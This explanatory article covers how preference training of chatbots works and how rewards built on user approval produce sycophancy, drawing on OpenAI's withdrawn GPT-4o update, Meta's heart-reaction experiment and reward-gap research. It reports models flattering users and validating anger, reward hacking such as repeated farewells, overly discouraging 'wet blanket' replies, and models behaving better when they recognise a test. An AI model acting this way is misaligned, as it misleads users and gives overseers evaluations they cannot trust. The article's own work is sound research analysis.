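# Rewarding accuracy, creativity and consistency as well as user approval in language-model training

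## How preference training works and where user approval enters it

Preference training is the stage of building a chatbot in which developers adjust a language model using judgements about which of its replies are better. It comes after pretraining, in which the model learns to predict the next piece of text from a huge amount of writing. The best-known form of preference training is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), which OpenAI used to make ChatGPT. The judgements can come from paid workers, users pressing a thumbs-up button, other language models or automatic tests.

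People tend to like replies that agree with them, so a model trained hard for approval drifts into sycophancy, which means endorsing or flattering the user when truth or sound judgement calls for something else. One proposed remedy is to also reward accuracy, creativity and consistency, each with its own score. Whether that can work depends a good deal on how training uses judgements of replies to change the model.

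### From comparisons to a reward

A freshly pretrained model continues text and does not reliably answer questions. In an example from the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a large pretrained model completes a phrase about the American president in 2006 with George W. Bush's name, then continues with stray web text about internet gambling law and the calendar. Developers therefore first fine-tune the model on sample questions with good answers to get a starting model that replies in the expected format. In reinforcement learning, this model is called a policy, meaning a probability distribution over replies to a prompt.

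In the next step, a rater reads a prompt and two replies and picks the better one. Some raters also record how much better it is (Anthropic's early work used an eight-point scale), but training usually uses only the choice itself. Comparison works well because people can often tell which of two answers is better even when they couldn't write the better one themselves.

Developers then fit a reward model, a network that reads a prompt and a reply and puts out one number. It is usually a copy of the starting model with a small added layer to produce the number. The fitting rule is the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons from 1952. If the reward model gives replies A and B the scores $r_A$ and $r_B$, the chance that a rater prefers A is the logistic function of the difference:

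$$P(A \text{ beats } B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

If response A scores 2 and response B scores 1, the difference of 1 gives a predicted chance of about 73% that the rater picks A. If the rater did pick A, the error that fitting tries to reduce is −ln 0.73, or about 0.31. If the rater picked B, the error is about 1.31, and fitting moves the two scores closer together or reverses them. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same 73%, since only the difference enters the formula. A reward of 2 therefore means that a response is likely to beat one that scores 1 on the same prompt, not that it is good.

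Reinforcement learning comes last. The policy generates replies to new prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimiser makes high-scoring replies more likely. The reward model, with its errors, replaces the human raters in this step. For InstructGPT, the 2022 OpenAI model that set the pattern, Lambert reports about 10,000 examples for the first step, 33,000 prompts for the reward model and 31,000 for reinforcement learning.

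To stop the policy from wandering anywhere the reward model happens to score highly, developers subtract a KL penalty, a charge for moving the reply probabilities away from those of the starting model. Training then maximises

$$\mathbb{E}\,[\,r(x,y)\,] - \beta\, \mathrm{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{\text{ref}})$$

where $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the reply, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ the starting model. The KL term (for Kullback-Leibler divergence) is the average, over replies that the policy itself writes, of $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$. The designer chooses $\beta$, and a larger value keeps the policy closer to where it began.

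The exact solution to this objective is a policy that gives each reply a probability proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$. Because the reward is in an exponent, a slight preference for flattery among raters can become a strong one in the trained model. Suppose the starting model is equally likely to write a plain reply and a flattering one, and the reward model scores the flattering one 0.2 higher. By the Bradley-Terry formula, that gap corresponds to raters choosing the flattering reply only 55% of the time. With $\beta = 0.1$, the ideal trained policy writes the flattering reply $e^2$, or about 7.4, times as often as the plain one. With $\beta = 0.5$, the factor is about 1.5.

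Training a model to raise a score also changes what the score measures. Reward hacking means raising the score without serving what it was meant to measure, and economists call the wider phenomenon Goodhart's law. Lambert mentions policies that pad their answers, sound overconfident, or repeat rare tokens that the reward model overvalues. He also reproduces an early demonstration from Anthropic, whose researchers in 2022 split their comparison data in half and fitted a reward model to each half. They trained a policy against one reward model, and after roughly 150,000 training samples, its gains no longer carried over to the other.

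A held-out reward model of that kind detects quirks of one network. It would not detect flattery if the raters behind both halves of the data liked being flattered, because both reward models would predict their preferences correctly. The fault would lie in using the raters' preferences to measure quality.

### DPO and GRPO

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) skips the separate reward model. Its inventors rearranged the exact solution above to express the reward as $\beta \ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$, up to a term that is the same for every reply to a prompt, and put that expression into the Bradley-Terry formula. The resulting rule works directly on pairs, making the winner more probable, relative to the starting model, than the loser. DPO is simple and takes little compute, and many open models have used it since late 2023. In its plain form, it treats every pair alike, whether the winner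 was far better or barely better. Lambert notes that the rule only widens the gap between winner and loser, and that in practice both can become less probable, with the freed probability perhaps going to replies that nobody compared. Plain DPO also receives only which reply won, so a designer who wants to reward accuracy or consistency has to apply those criteria when the winners are chosen, before training begins.

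Group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced, keeps explicit rewards but changes how the optimiser uses them. The older standard algorithm, PPO, needs four models in memory at once, as Wang, Ramnath and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training*, point out: the policy, the starting model, the reward model and a value model that estimates how much reward to expect. GRPO drops the value model. It samples a group of replies to the same prompt and compares each with the group's average. The result is the reply's advantage, which sets how strongly training reinforces it:

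$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1,\dots,r_G)}$$

If four replies earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0, the first gets an advantage of about 1.73 and the others about −0.58. Rewards of 5.1, 5, 5 and 5 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the rewards, so a reply that is slightly more pleasant than three others is reinforced as strongly as one correct solution among three failures. Some researchers leave out the division for this reason, but Lambert observes that hard prompts on which only one attempt succeeds then count for less.

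Companies now use a much longer training process than the original three steps, with many rounds of training. Some train separate specialist models for different skills, then teach a single model to imitate them all (Kimi K3, a Chinese model, had nine such specialists). Preference training is still one of several stages, and the one where judgements of taste and tone have the most influence.

### Whose judgement the reward contains

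Paid raters and ordinary users judge replies under quite different conditions, though writers often group both under "human feedback." A growing share of training uses no human judgment of the reply.

Paid raters follow written guidelines. OpenAI published its guidelines for InstructGPT, which Lambert describes in *Lecture 8* of his course on preference training as pages of guidance on ranking replies as helpful, truthful and harmless. A company can tell raters to look up claims or mark down replies that merely agree with the user, but it cannot ensure that charming replies won't sway them. Lambert lists sycophancy among the biases that pass from preference data into models, and traces it to human tendencies that the labelling criteria often omit. The preferred reply may also be incorrect, because raters have to choose one even when both are wrong.

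Users reacting to replies in a product follow no guidelines. They press thumbs-up or thumbs-down, choose between two replies shown side by side, or indirectly show what they thought by closing the tab or asking again. A reward signal based on how much users like replies is an approval signal. It is plentiful and comes from the people the product is for, and a thumbs-down often marks a real failure. But in a product, the user who judges a reply nearly always wrote the prompt too, including any mistaken belief in it. Lambert mentions an open question, prompted by the researcher John Schulman, about whether the person who writes a prompt should be allowed to label the replies to it, because of the risk of sycophancy. Not every company trains on user reactions, and some use them only to compare versions of a model.

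Automatic checks score a reply without relying on anyone's opinion of it. A program compares a mathematical answer with the known one, runs code against unit tests (small programs that check whether other code behaves as it should), or confirms that every sentence of a poem starts with the letter g. Training on such checks is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. Wang and colleagues call this a stronger signal than subjective judgement where correctness can be verified. Flattery doesn't help a reply pass these checks, but they cover only some of the qualities that matter. The check for the letter g, for example, doesn't measure whether the poem is any good.

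Many teams also use a language model to judge responses because it is cheaper than paying human raters. The model can apply guidelines as paid raters do, and it can have the same biases.

One training run can combine all these judgements. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes a set of weighted reward signals for whether answers are correct, helpful, safe, in line with the company's written rules for model behaviour, and liked by users. The company wrote it after withdrawing an April 2025 update to its GPT-4o model. The update's training had added a signal from users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. User approval can therefore enter training as a signal with its own weight. Even if that weight is set to zero, approval can still enter through the taste of raters who are supposed to be judging something else.

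### What one number hides

A user might write that lightning never strikes the same place twice and ask for a cheerful line saying so for a hiking club's safety leaflet. One reply corrects the belief in a stiff sentence, and another supplies the cheerful line. Suppose raters generally value truth and warmth about equally, and the reward model has learned this. It gives the first reply 2 for being right and the second 2 for being pleasant. The Bradley-Terry formula then predicts that raters would choose each reply half the time, and GRPO assigns both the same advantage, so training does not favor the true one.

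A real reward model does not keep the two parts separate. It learns only from which replies won and which lost, so nobody can work out the components from the total score. According to Lambert, these include helpfulness, honesty, tone, format, length, the rater's culture, and even the layout of the screen on which the rater chose. *Aligning Large Language Models with Searcher Preferences* (2026), which covers models that answer search queries, makes the same criticism of standard RLHF. It separates near-binary requirements that a reply must meet from the qualities that make one acceptable reply better than another.

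*Pressure, What Pressure?* (2026) applies the argument to sycophancy. A reply that adopts the opinion a user is pressing, and ignores the evidence in the prompt, can earn almost the same reward as a correct one, so the optimiser has no signal to distinguish them. The paper proposes splitting the reward into components. Its argument is sound when the rewards are equal, but when they are only nearly equal the result is less predictable, because GRPO's scaling can magnify the small difference, which may favour the sycophantic reply. Splitting the reward also does not end reward hacking. The same paper reports that, without a minimum length, the policy began producing very short replies, such as a single hedging sentence, which all earned the same low reward, and learning stopped.

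### Accuracy, creativity and consistency

The proposal under study is to score three qualities separately and let each of them count in training alongside approval.

A reply is accurate when its claims are true and its answer or code does what the prompt required. The confidence it expresses also matters, so presenting a guess as established fact is a fault.

A reply is creative when it differs from what the model would ordinarily write and still does what the prompt asked for well. Both conditions are necessary, since a string of random words is unusual but useless.

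A model is consistent when it gives the same substantive answer to questions that mean the same thing, regardless of their wording or any opinion the user has voiced. It should also not contradict itself within a conversation unless new evidence or a better argument justifies changing its answer.

Accuracy is the most objective of the three, because evaluators can often check it against a reference answer, a test suite or a source document. For questions such as whether a business plan is sensible, a judge has to decide. Consistency is comparatively easy to test, because it requires only comparing replies from the same model, with some judgement about whether two passages amount to the same answer. Since this doesn't involve checking facts, a model can get a perfect consistency score while being wrong every time.

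Assessing creativity depends mostly on judgement. A program can measure how much a reply differs from others, but not whether the difference is an improvement. A creativity criterion is needed because RLHF can make output less diverse, which Lambert and Calandra listed among its known side effects in *The Alignment Ceiling* (2023). Ordinary reward models, however, assess creativity poorly. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) tested them on 1,800 pairs of texts, in two languages, after removing differences in grammar, factual accuracy and length. The models matched human preferences 52.7% of the time, where guessing would give 50%. Reward models that write out their reasoning before choosing reached 81.8%, so the human preferences were not just random. Both kinds of model did far better in some genres than in others.

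A rater choosing between two poems has little to go on except which one pleases them more, so a creativity score built from users' reactions would be a second approval signal.

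## What happened when chatbots were trained on user approval

OpenAI and Meta have both published accounts of training a publicly used chatbot partly on users' reactions. OpenAI added these reactions in an ordinary product update in April 2025 and withdrew the resulting model within days. Meta ran an experiment on real users with three versions of one model that differed only in how much weight training gave to user approval. OpenAI's account is most useful for understanding how a sycophantic model passed a company's release tests, and the measurements come from Meta's.

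### OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI had released five major updates to GPT-4o in about a year, mostly to change its personality and make it more helpful. The company usually tested many small training changes separately, then combined the promising ones in a single model and evaluated that model. The candidate changes for April included the thumbs-up and thumbs-down signal, changes to memory (which lets ChatGPT draw on a user's earlier conversations) and fresher data.

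The update began reaching users on Thursday 24 April and reached all of them by Friday. The new model flattered people. It also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse, which worried OpenAI more because so many people were asking ChatGPT for personal advice. By Sunday the company had concluded that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions a model receives before a conversation starts, to dampen the behaviour. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours.

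OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the failure to too much attention to short-term feedback. In a longer post-mortem on 2 May, OpenAI wrote that each change had looked beneficial on its own, but that together the changes had weakened its primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

Adding a thumbs signal can help tip training towards flattery even if no one lowers the primary signal's weight. Suppose the existing signals favour a plain reply over a flattering one by 0.2 points. The thumbs signal shifts the balance 0.15 points towards flattery, and another change shifts it a further 0.1. Either change alone leaves the plain reply ahead, so a team that tests them separately sees no reversal. Together they put the flattering reply ahead by 0.05, and training begins to favour it.

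OpenAI called its diagnosis of the incident an early assessment and wrote that user feedback had "likely" amplified ChatGPT's shift toward sycophancy. People often cite the incident as proof that thumbs-up data caused the sycophancy, which is a stronger claim than OpenAI made. Memory also made sycophancy worse in some cases, though the company had no evidence of a broad effect. OpenAI did not publish the weights of its reward signals or identify the primary one. It also reported no training run without the thumbs signal, a comparison that would show how much that signal contributed.

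### How the update passed its tests

OpenAI described its release process in more detail than the training. The company ran the new model on fixed sets of prompts covering mathematics, coding, chat and personality, and the results generally looked good. It also ran safety tests that could block a launch, but those mostly concerned harm by malicious users, so a model that is too eager to please a well-meaning user can easily pass them.

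OpenAI then ran an A/B test, giving the new model to a small share of users and comparing their behaviour with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. The measures in such a test included thumbs-up and thumbs-down rates, choices between two replies shown side by side, and patterns of use. OpenAI had therefore added thumbs data to the training and then counted the same kind of data as evidence that the training had gone well. A good result could confirm that people liked the replies more, but not whether the replies were better or only more agreeable.

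The only warning came from some of the staff who talked to the model before launch, in sessions that OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks," and who said its behaviour felt slightly off. They were more concerned about its tone and style, and nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while. OpenAI had researchers working on related problems, such as models mirroring users and users relying on them emotionally, but it had no release test for sycophancy.

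The people deciding on the launch had favourable metrics, but testers had a vague sense that something was off. They went with the metrics, which OpenAI later called the wrong decision. The mistake is understandable, because a tester's unease carries little weight against a metric, and there was no sycophancy test to measure what the testers had noticed.

OpenAI promised to treat personality, reliability, deception and hallucination (stating made-up things as fact) as problems that can block a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B results are good. It also said it would add sycophancy tests to the release process, test some models on volunteers first, and publish known limitations with each update.

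In its first statement, OpenAI had also promised to revise its use of feedback to "heavily weight long-term user satisfaction." This would help when users eventually discover that flattering advice was bad. But long-term satisfaction is still a form of approval, and someone can be satisfied for years with an adviser who always agrees. It is also harder to train on, because a user's decision to come back next month doesn't show which reply led to it.

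### Meta's heart-reaction experiment

In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback*, Han, Chen and colleagues (2025) worked with Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Users can press and hold a reply to give it a heart, and they do this for about one reply in a thousand. The researchers chose hearts partly because they were associated with users returning. For new users, each 10-percentage-point increase in the share of replies hearted on the first day was associated with 8% higher odds of still being active in the second week. The same increase was associated with 5% higher odds for thumbs-up and 7% lower odds for thumbs-down. The analysis controlled for how much people used the chatbot on the first day. But people who already enjoy talking to a chatbot probably give more hearts and return more often, so the figures don't show that earning a heart makes users return.

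The team then trained a reward model to predict hearts. Each of its million training examples contained up to ten turns of conversation, the user's latest message, the reply and a label for whether the reply got a heart. Hearted replies made up 10% of the examples, far above their real share, to give the model enough of them to learn from. Unlike reward models that learn from pairs of replies to the same prompt, this one learned from each conversation separately, so it had to distinguish hearts earned by the reply from hearts with other causes, such as a user who was already in a grateful mood. In a side experiment on public data, learning from unpaired examples lowered accuracy by only about 3%. On 5,000 later conversations, the finished model had about an 85% chance of scoring a randomly chosen hearted reply above a randomly chosen unhearted one.

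High-scoring replies tended to be warm and encouraging, and many were farewells. The reward model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual replies, and the researchers concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style. It also gave lower scores to some justified refusals, since people rarely put a heart on a refusal. Filtering the training data barely helped, so the team relied on a separate safety reward to counteract this.

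For the main experiment, the researchers trained a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 model with three reward models. One scored helpfulness and was trained on expert annotators' comparisons, one scored safety, and one predicted hearts, the measure of user approval. Each reward model had its own set of prompts. The Llama model wrote four replies to each prompt, and training made the reply that the relevant reward model scored highest more likely, subject to a KL penalty. Helpfulness always had a weight of 0.7 and safety 0.3, while the weight for approval was 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

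| Measure | Approval weight 0 | Approval weight 0.1 | Approval weight 0.3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heart reactions from live users | baseline | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Safety violations on test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Wrongful refusals on test prompts | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The heart figures come from a live test in which Meta randomly assigned users to one of the three versions, with at least a million prompts per version. At the baseline rate, a million prompts yield only about 1,000 hearts; the lighter weight (0.1) added roughly 100 and the heavier one (0.3) added 280. The paper's 95% confidence intervals correspond to gains of about 1% to 19% for the lighter weight and 19% to 37% for the heavier one. These intervals are probably too narrow, because the calculation treats every prompt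 as independent even though one user may send many. The gain from the heavier weight is still solid, but the gain from the lighter one could be close to zero.

### What the approval weight cost

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% at the lighter weight and 16% at the heavier one. Only differences between reward-model scores are meaningful, so the gaps of 0.07 and 0.25 matter more than the percentages. If these are ordinary Bradley-Terry scores, annotators would prefer the baseline's reply to the lightly trained version's about 52% of the time, a loss that is hard to notice. They would prefer it to the heavily trained version's about 56% of the time, which is a real but moderate loss.

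Helpfulness declined gradually as the approval weight increased. The lighter weight raised hearts by 9.7% and lowered helpfulness by 0.07 points. The heavier weight raised hearts by another 18 percentage points and lowered helpfulness by another 0.18 points, a somewhat larger loss for each additional heart. Safety violations rose by 1.4 percentage points at the lighter weight and no further at the heavier one.

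The fall in helpfulness is odd because the researchers generally found helpfulness and hearts to be positively correlated. They attribute it to training's limited budget, which means that effort spent on approval is not available for anything else. Adding 0.3 to weights that previously summed to 1 cuts helpfulness from 70% of the total to about 54%. Some of the loss may therefore have come from training less on helpfulness, and some from approval working against it. To separate the two effects, Meta would have needed a fourth version with the extra weight on something unrelated. The same uncertainty applies to OpenAI's diagnosis that its primary signal had become weaker.

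The "bye" figures are easier to explain, because people often put a heart on the last message of a pleasant conversation. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to get one. The heart-predicting model learned this association, and the policy then learned to say goodbye. In one example, a user greets the chatbot and it replies that it was nice chatting and wishes them a wonderful day. In another, a user types gibberish several times and gets a new goodbye each time. This is a clear case of reward hacking, since the goodbyes don't help a user who wants to keep talking.

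Meta's summary lists visible reward hacking only for the version with the heavier weight on user approval, because only that version repeated its farewells. But the lighter weight, 0.1, had already nearly tripled the share of replies containing "bye," and both versions ended their replies with a follow-up question about half as often as the baseline did. Someone reading a sample of replies would probably have missed the habit at the lighter weight. The researchers found that trying several weights was an effective way to limit the problem, and they suggested counting approval only when the helpfulness score is high.

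The experiment provides less evidence about sycophancy, because the published measures cover helpfulness, safety, tone, length and farewells, but not whether the trained versions agreed more often with users who were wrong. Replies became more cheerful and contained more exclamation marks, while their length hardly changed. Hearts increased most in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship, where there is often no correct answer to check a reply against. A reward model that can't distinguish true statements from false ones would at least not protect accuracy, so more agreement with false beliefs would not be surprising. Neither Meta nor OpenAI has reported how much sycophancy a given weight on user approval produces.

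### The case for using users' reactions

Neither result means developers should ignore what users think. Han and colleagues argue that standard RLHF trains models to please annotators who follow a company's guidelines, on the assumption that those annotators represent the product's users. That assumption is weak when the public is very large and varied. Users also know things that an annotator can't, such as whether a suggested repair worked or whether a reply to a sad message felt kind. It is hard to see whose judgement of tone should count for more than theirs.

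User reactions are also predictable. The researchers used the heart-predicting model to score the replies of ten earlier versions of Meta's chatbot to a fixed set of 10,000 prompts. The average scores had a correlation of 0.95 with the changes in heart reactions recorded in live tests. A company with such a model can estimate how users will react to a new version without exposing anyone to it.

However, none of those ten versions had been trained directly to raise the predicted rate of hearts. When Meta trained on that score, the average prediction rose by about 18% at the lighter weight and 33% at the heavier one, while actual hearts rose by 9.7% and 28%. The predictions put the two versions in the right order but overstated the gains, as one would expect after training against a score. Even a perfect score would predict only how often users send hearts. The researchers advise using it for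 release decisions only alongside checks of helpfulness, factuality, safety and instruction following, because on its own it mainly captures positive tone.

Negative reactions may be more informative than positive ones. OpenAI noted in its post-mortem that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong. But it doesn't show what went wrong, and users may also give one when a reply corrects their favourite theory. These problems matter less if developers treat a thumbs-down as a sign of a possible fault and judge the reply by other means.

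OpenAI now uses user complaints to select the conversations for one of its accuracy tests, but not to grade the model's answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6* (2026), a system card (a developer's published report on a model's safety tests) for the models that became ChatGPT's defaults in August 2026, describes a test set of past conversations in which users had flagged a factual error. A language model with web access checks the new model's claims. GPT-5.6 Sol, the stronger of the two new models, made roughly 60% fewer factual errors than its predecessor on this set and on two others. The same approach could work in training, with complaints used to select the prompts and an accuracy check used to set the reward.

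### What laboratories have said about sycophancy since

OpenAI trained its next major model to be less sycophantic. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) explains that the company took conversations representative of real use, scored the model's replies for sycophancy, and used the score as a reward signal. OpenAI said it went beyond changing the system prompt, its emergency fix in April, because prompts are easy to change but have a more limited effect than further training.

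On a fixed set of messages likely to provoke sycophancy, GPT-4o scored 0.145, GPT-5's fast model 0.052 and its reasoning model 0.040 (lower is better). OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of replies to real users in early A/B tests. It was 69% less common with the fast model than with GPT-4o among free users, and 75% less common among paying users.

These are large improvements. The live measurement is the better evidence, because a model can improve on the kind of conversation it was trained on without improving as much elsewhere. But the results don't isolate the effect of the new reward, because GPT-5 differed from GPT-4o in many other ways and OpenAI didn't publish a version trained without the sycophancy score. OpenAI also didn't give the score's weight or say whether the same grader marked replies in training and in the test. If the same grader did both, some of the offline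 gain could reflect what that grader overlooks. Recovery from the April update doesn't explain the improvement, because the comparison used the latest GPT-4o, not the version OpenAI had withdrawn.

OpenAI's later reports deal more with related problems. *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) covers an October update, developed with more than 170 mental health experts, to improve how ChatGPT responds to people in distress. It reports 65–80% fewer replies that fell short of the desired behaviour. This overlaps with the April failure, when the model reinforced negative emotions, but a reply can handle distress badly without flattering the user.

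The August 2026 card for GPT-5.6 has no section on sycophancy. The nearest measure is emotional reliance, which OpenAI tests in long conversations with simulated users who try to draw out bad replies. The previous default model gave acceptable replies 98.9% of the time, and GPT-5.6 Sol 96.1%. OpenAI considers the two models largely comparable on this measure and saw no increase in undesirable replies in live tests. A month later, OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) attributed better alignment to changes ranging from the pretraining data to the grading of replies in reinforcement learning. Its safety overview emphasises respecting security boundaries and staying within the scope of a task, and does not mention sycophancy. The GPT-5 card is more useful for designing a reward because it reports that OpenAI scored sycophancy during training.

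Anthropic also assesses new models for sycophancy. The system card for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, lists it as a subject of the alignment assessment, alongside sabotage and awareness of being tested. This awareness matters for any sycophancy score because a model that recognises a test might behave better there than with real users. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 mentioned such awareness significantly more often than earlier models.

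The same assessment found much less sycophancy than in Sonnet 4.6, but slightly more of what Anthropic calls "wet blanket" responses, which are too discouraging, dismissive or moralising. The two changes may be unrelated. Still, if a reward only penalises agreement, a model could get a perfect score by finding fault with everything, including a user's good ideas. A sycophancy test therefore needs cases where the user is right as well as cases where the user is wrong.

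## Measuring whether a reward favours agreement over truth

OpenAI recognised GPT-4o's sycophancy only after training and releasing the model. A designer can look for sycophancy earlier, because the reward can score sample replies before training starts. If replies that agree with a user's false belief get a higher average score than replies that correct it, training will tend to make the model agree more. The difference between the two averages is the reward gap. In *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026) derived the conditions under which such a gap makes a model more sycophantic, and measured the gap in three public reward models.

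### How training amplifies a behaviour

In its exact solution, KL-penalised training multiplies the starting probability of each reply by $e^{r/\beta}$. It is convenient to write $s$ for $1/\beta$ and call it the optimisation strength, since a larger value lets the reward move the policy further. Each reply then has a weight $w = e^{s\,r}$, and the trained policy is

$$\pi(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\; w(x,y)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

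where $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}$ is the average over replies that the starting model writes. Dividing by the average weight makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Now let $g$ be 1 for replies that show some behaviour and 0 for the rest, so that the average of $g$ is how often the behaviour occurs. Before training this is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]$, and after training it is $\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w]/\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]$. Subtracting the first from the second gives

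$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[g] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g] = \frac{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g\,w] - \mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[g]\,\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]} = \frac{\text{Cov}_{\text{ref}}(g, w)}{\mathbb{E}_{\text{ref}}[w]}$$

Because the average weight is always positive, the behaviour becomes more common exactly when its covariance with the weight is positive, that is, when replies showing it have a higher average weight than replies that don't. The identity holds for any behaviour, so a designer can also use it to track several criteria at once.

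In an invented example, a user states a false belief, and the starting model agrees with probability 0.3. Agreeing replies get a reward of 1.0, correcting replies get 0.5, and the optimisation strength is 2. Agreeing replies therefore have a weight of $e^2 \approx 7.39$ and correcting replies a weight of $e^1 \approx 2.72$. The average weight is 0.3 × 7.39 + 0.7 × 2.72 = 4.12. After training, the model agrees with probability 0.3 × 7.39 / 4.12, or about 0.54. The identity gives the same rise of 0.24, because the covariance is 0.3 × 0.7 × (7.39 − 2.72) = 0.98, and 0.98 / 4.12 is about 0.24. Subtracting a penalty of 0.5 from the reward of every agreeing reply makes both weights 2.72, which leaves the probability of agreement at 0.3.

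The rise also depends on how often the starting model agrees. If it agreed only 1% of the time, the same training would raise that to 2.7%, and Shapira and colleagues infer that a model confident in its own knowledge is nearly safe from amplification. That is reassuring only at low training strength. At a strength of 10 (a β of 0.1), the same gap would raise agreement from 1% to 60%.

When optimisation is weak, the sign of the reward gap determines whether training makes the model agree more or less often. When optimisation is strong, a few very high-scoring replies can outweigh all the others. Suppose correcting replies all score 1, while nine in ten agreeing replies score 0 and the tenth scores 5. Agreeing replies average 0.5, so the gap is −0.5, which suggests that training will reduce agreement. But at a strength of 1, agreeing replies have an average weight of 15.7, against 2.7 for corrections.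 A model that agreed 30% of the time before training would agree 71% of the time afterwards. A designer should therefore compare average weights, at the strength training will use, as well as average rewards.

### Scoring agreeing and correcting replies

To measure the gap, Shapira and colleagues took questions from standard factual tests and added pressure from a user. In one version, the user suggests an answer but says they're really not sure. In the other, the user doubts the model's first answer and asks whether the model is sure. For each prompt, a language model wrote 64 replies when told to support the user's view and 64 when told to put accuracy first. In one example, the user guesses that muscle turns into fat without exercise. An agreeing reply confirms this and makes up a mechanism, while a correcting reply explains that muscle can shrink but doesn't become fat.

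Three public reward models then scored all 128 replies. Replies that agreed with the user had the higher average score on roughly 30 to 40% of prompts. This share was slightly higher when the user challenged an earlier answer. It was similar for all three reward models, although the largest had more than ten times as many parameters as the smallest.

The reward favoured correction on most prompts, but whether training would make a model more or less sycophantic overall also depends on the size of the reward gaps. Some of these gaps may be noise. With 64 replies in each group, chance alone can easily produce a gap of up to about a third of the typical spread within a group.

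A more serious problem is that the two instructions may change the style of the replies as well as their content. If agreeing replies are more encouraging or less hedged, a reward model that scores that style highly will seem to favour agreement. Shapira and colleagues acknowledge this and did not control for length or strength of sentiment. A reward model may also score the wrong answer higher simply because it can't distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

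One way to separate these causes is to score the same replies again with the user's opinion removed from the prompt. The replies have to avoid phrases such as "you're right", which make no sense without the opinion. If the correcting reply scores 1.0 higher than the agreeing reply without the opinion, but only 0.2 higher with it, the opinion has shifted the comparison 0.8 towards agreement. Style and ignorance can't easily explain that shift, because they are the same in both cases.

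The three reward models are also small and old by current standards. *One Bias After Another* (2026) includes newer ones in a related test of how often a reward model that scored the right answer higher switches to a wrong one when the user suggests it. A DeBERTa model, from the same family as the smallest that Shapira and colleagues used, switched on 55 to 87% of questions, depending on the question set. Skywork-Qwen-8B, a newer model, switched much less often, on 20 to 37%. But another model with 8 billion parameters, from AllenAI, still ranged from 27 to 76%, so a designer can't assume that a newer or larger reward model is safe. Trying to fix the models by removing an "agreement" direction from their internal activations had inconsistent results. It cut Skywork's switching from 37% to 16% on one question set and raised AllenAI's from 76% to 89% on another.

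Shapira and colleagues also used best-of-N sampling to check whether the reward gap predicts behaviour. In this method, a model writes N replies to a prompt and the reward model picks the highest-scoring one. This involves no training, but raising N has much the same effect as stronger training, because it favours whatever the high-scoring replies have in common. They split the prompts by the sign of the gap and had a different language model write the replies. As N grew, the selected replies agreed with the user more often on prompts with a positive gap and less often on prompts with a negative gap.

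The test is a little circular, since the same reward model measured the gap and picked the replies. But the gap came from replies that one model wrote under instructions to agree with the user or correct them, and the prediction held for replies that another model wrote without those instructions. The researchers have less evidence from actual training. In their one comparison, a model trained with PPO was more sycophantic than the version it started from, which fits the theory but could have other causes.

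### Why rewards favour agreement

If a reward model fits its comparison data perfectly under the Bradley-Terry formula, the average reward gap between agreeing and correcting replies equals the average log-odds that raters choose the agreeing one. Measuring the reward can therefore give a different answer from counting wins in the preference data. Suppose agreeing replies win 60% of the time in nine-tenths of the pairs, but only 1% of the time in the remaining tenth, where they are absurd. They win 54% of comparisons overall, but the average log-odds is about −0.09 because a 1% win rate has a large negative log-odds. The fitted reward therefore slightly favours correction.

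The best-known evidence that raters reward agreement comes from Anthropic. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 compare 15,000 pairs of replies on 23 features, such as which was more truthful or closer to the user's beliefs. They then fitted a statistical model to predict raters' choices from those features. Matching the user's beliefs was consistently among the best predictors. Raters also rewarded truthfulness, and no single feature changed a reply's chance of being chosen by more than about 6 percentage points.

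The same researchers tested the reward model behind Claude 2 on 266 misconceptions. It scored a persuasive sycophantic reply above a bare correction 95% of the time. Corrections that explained the mistake usually scored higher than the sycophantic reply, but on the hardest misconceptions they scored lower 45% of the time. These sycophantic replies were the best of 4,096 attempts, so corrections would outscore ordinary ones more often. Because corrections score better when they explain the mistake, a test that used only bare corrections would make the reward look worse than it is.

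Crowd workers also tended to prefer the explained corrections, though less reliably as the misconceptions got harder. They were at a disadvantage because they could not look anything up, but they were not the people who held the mistaken belief.

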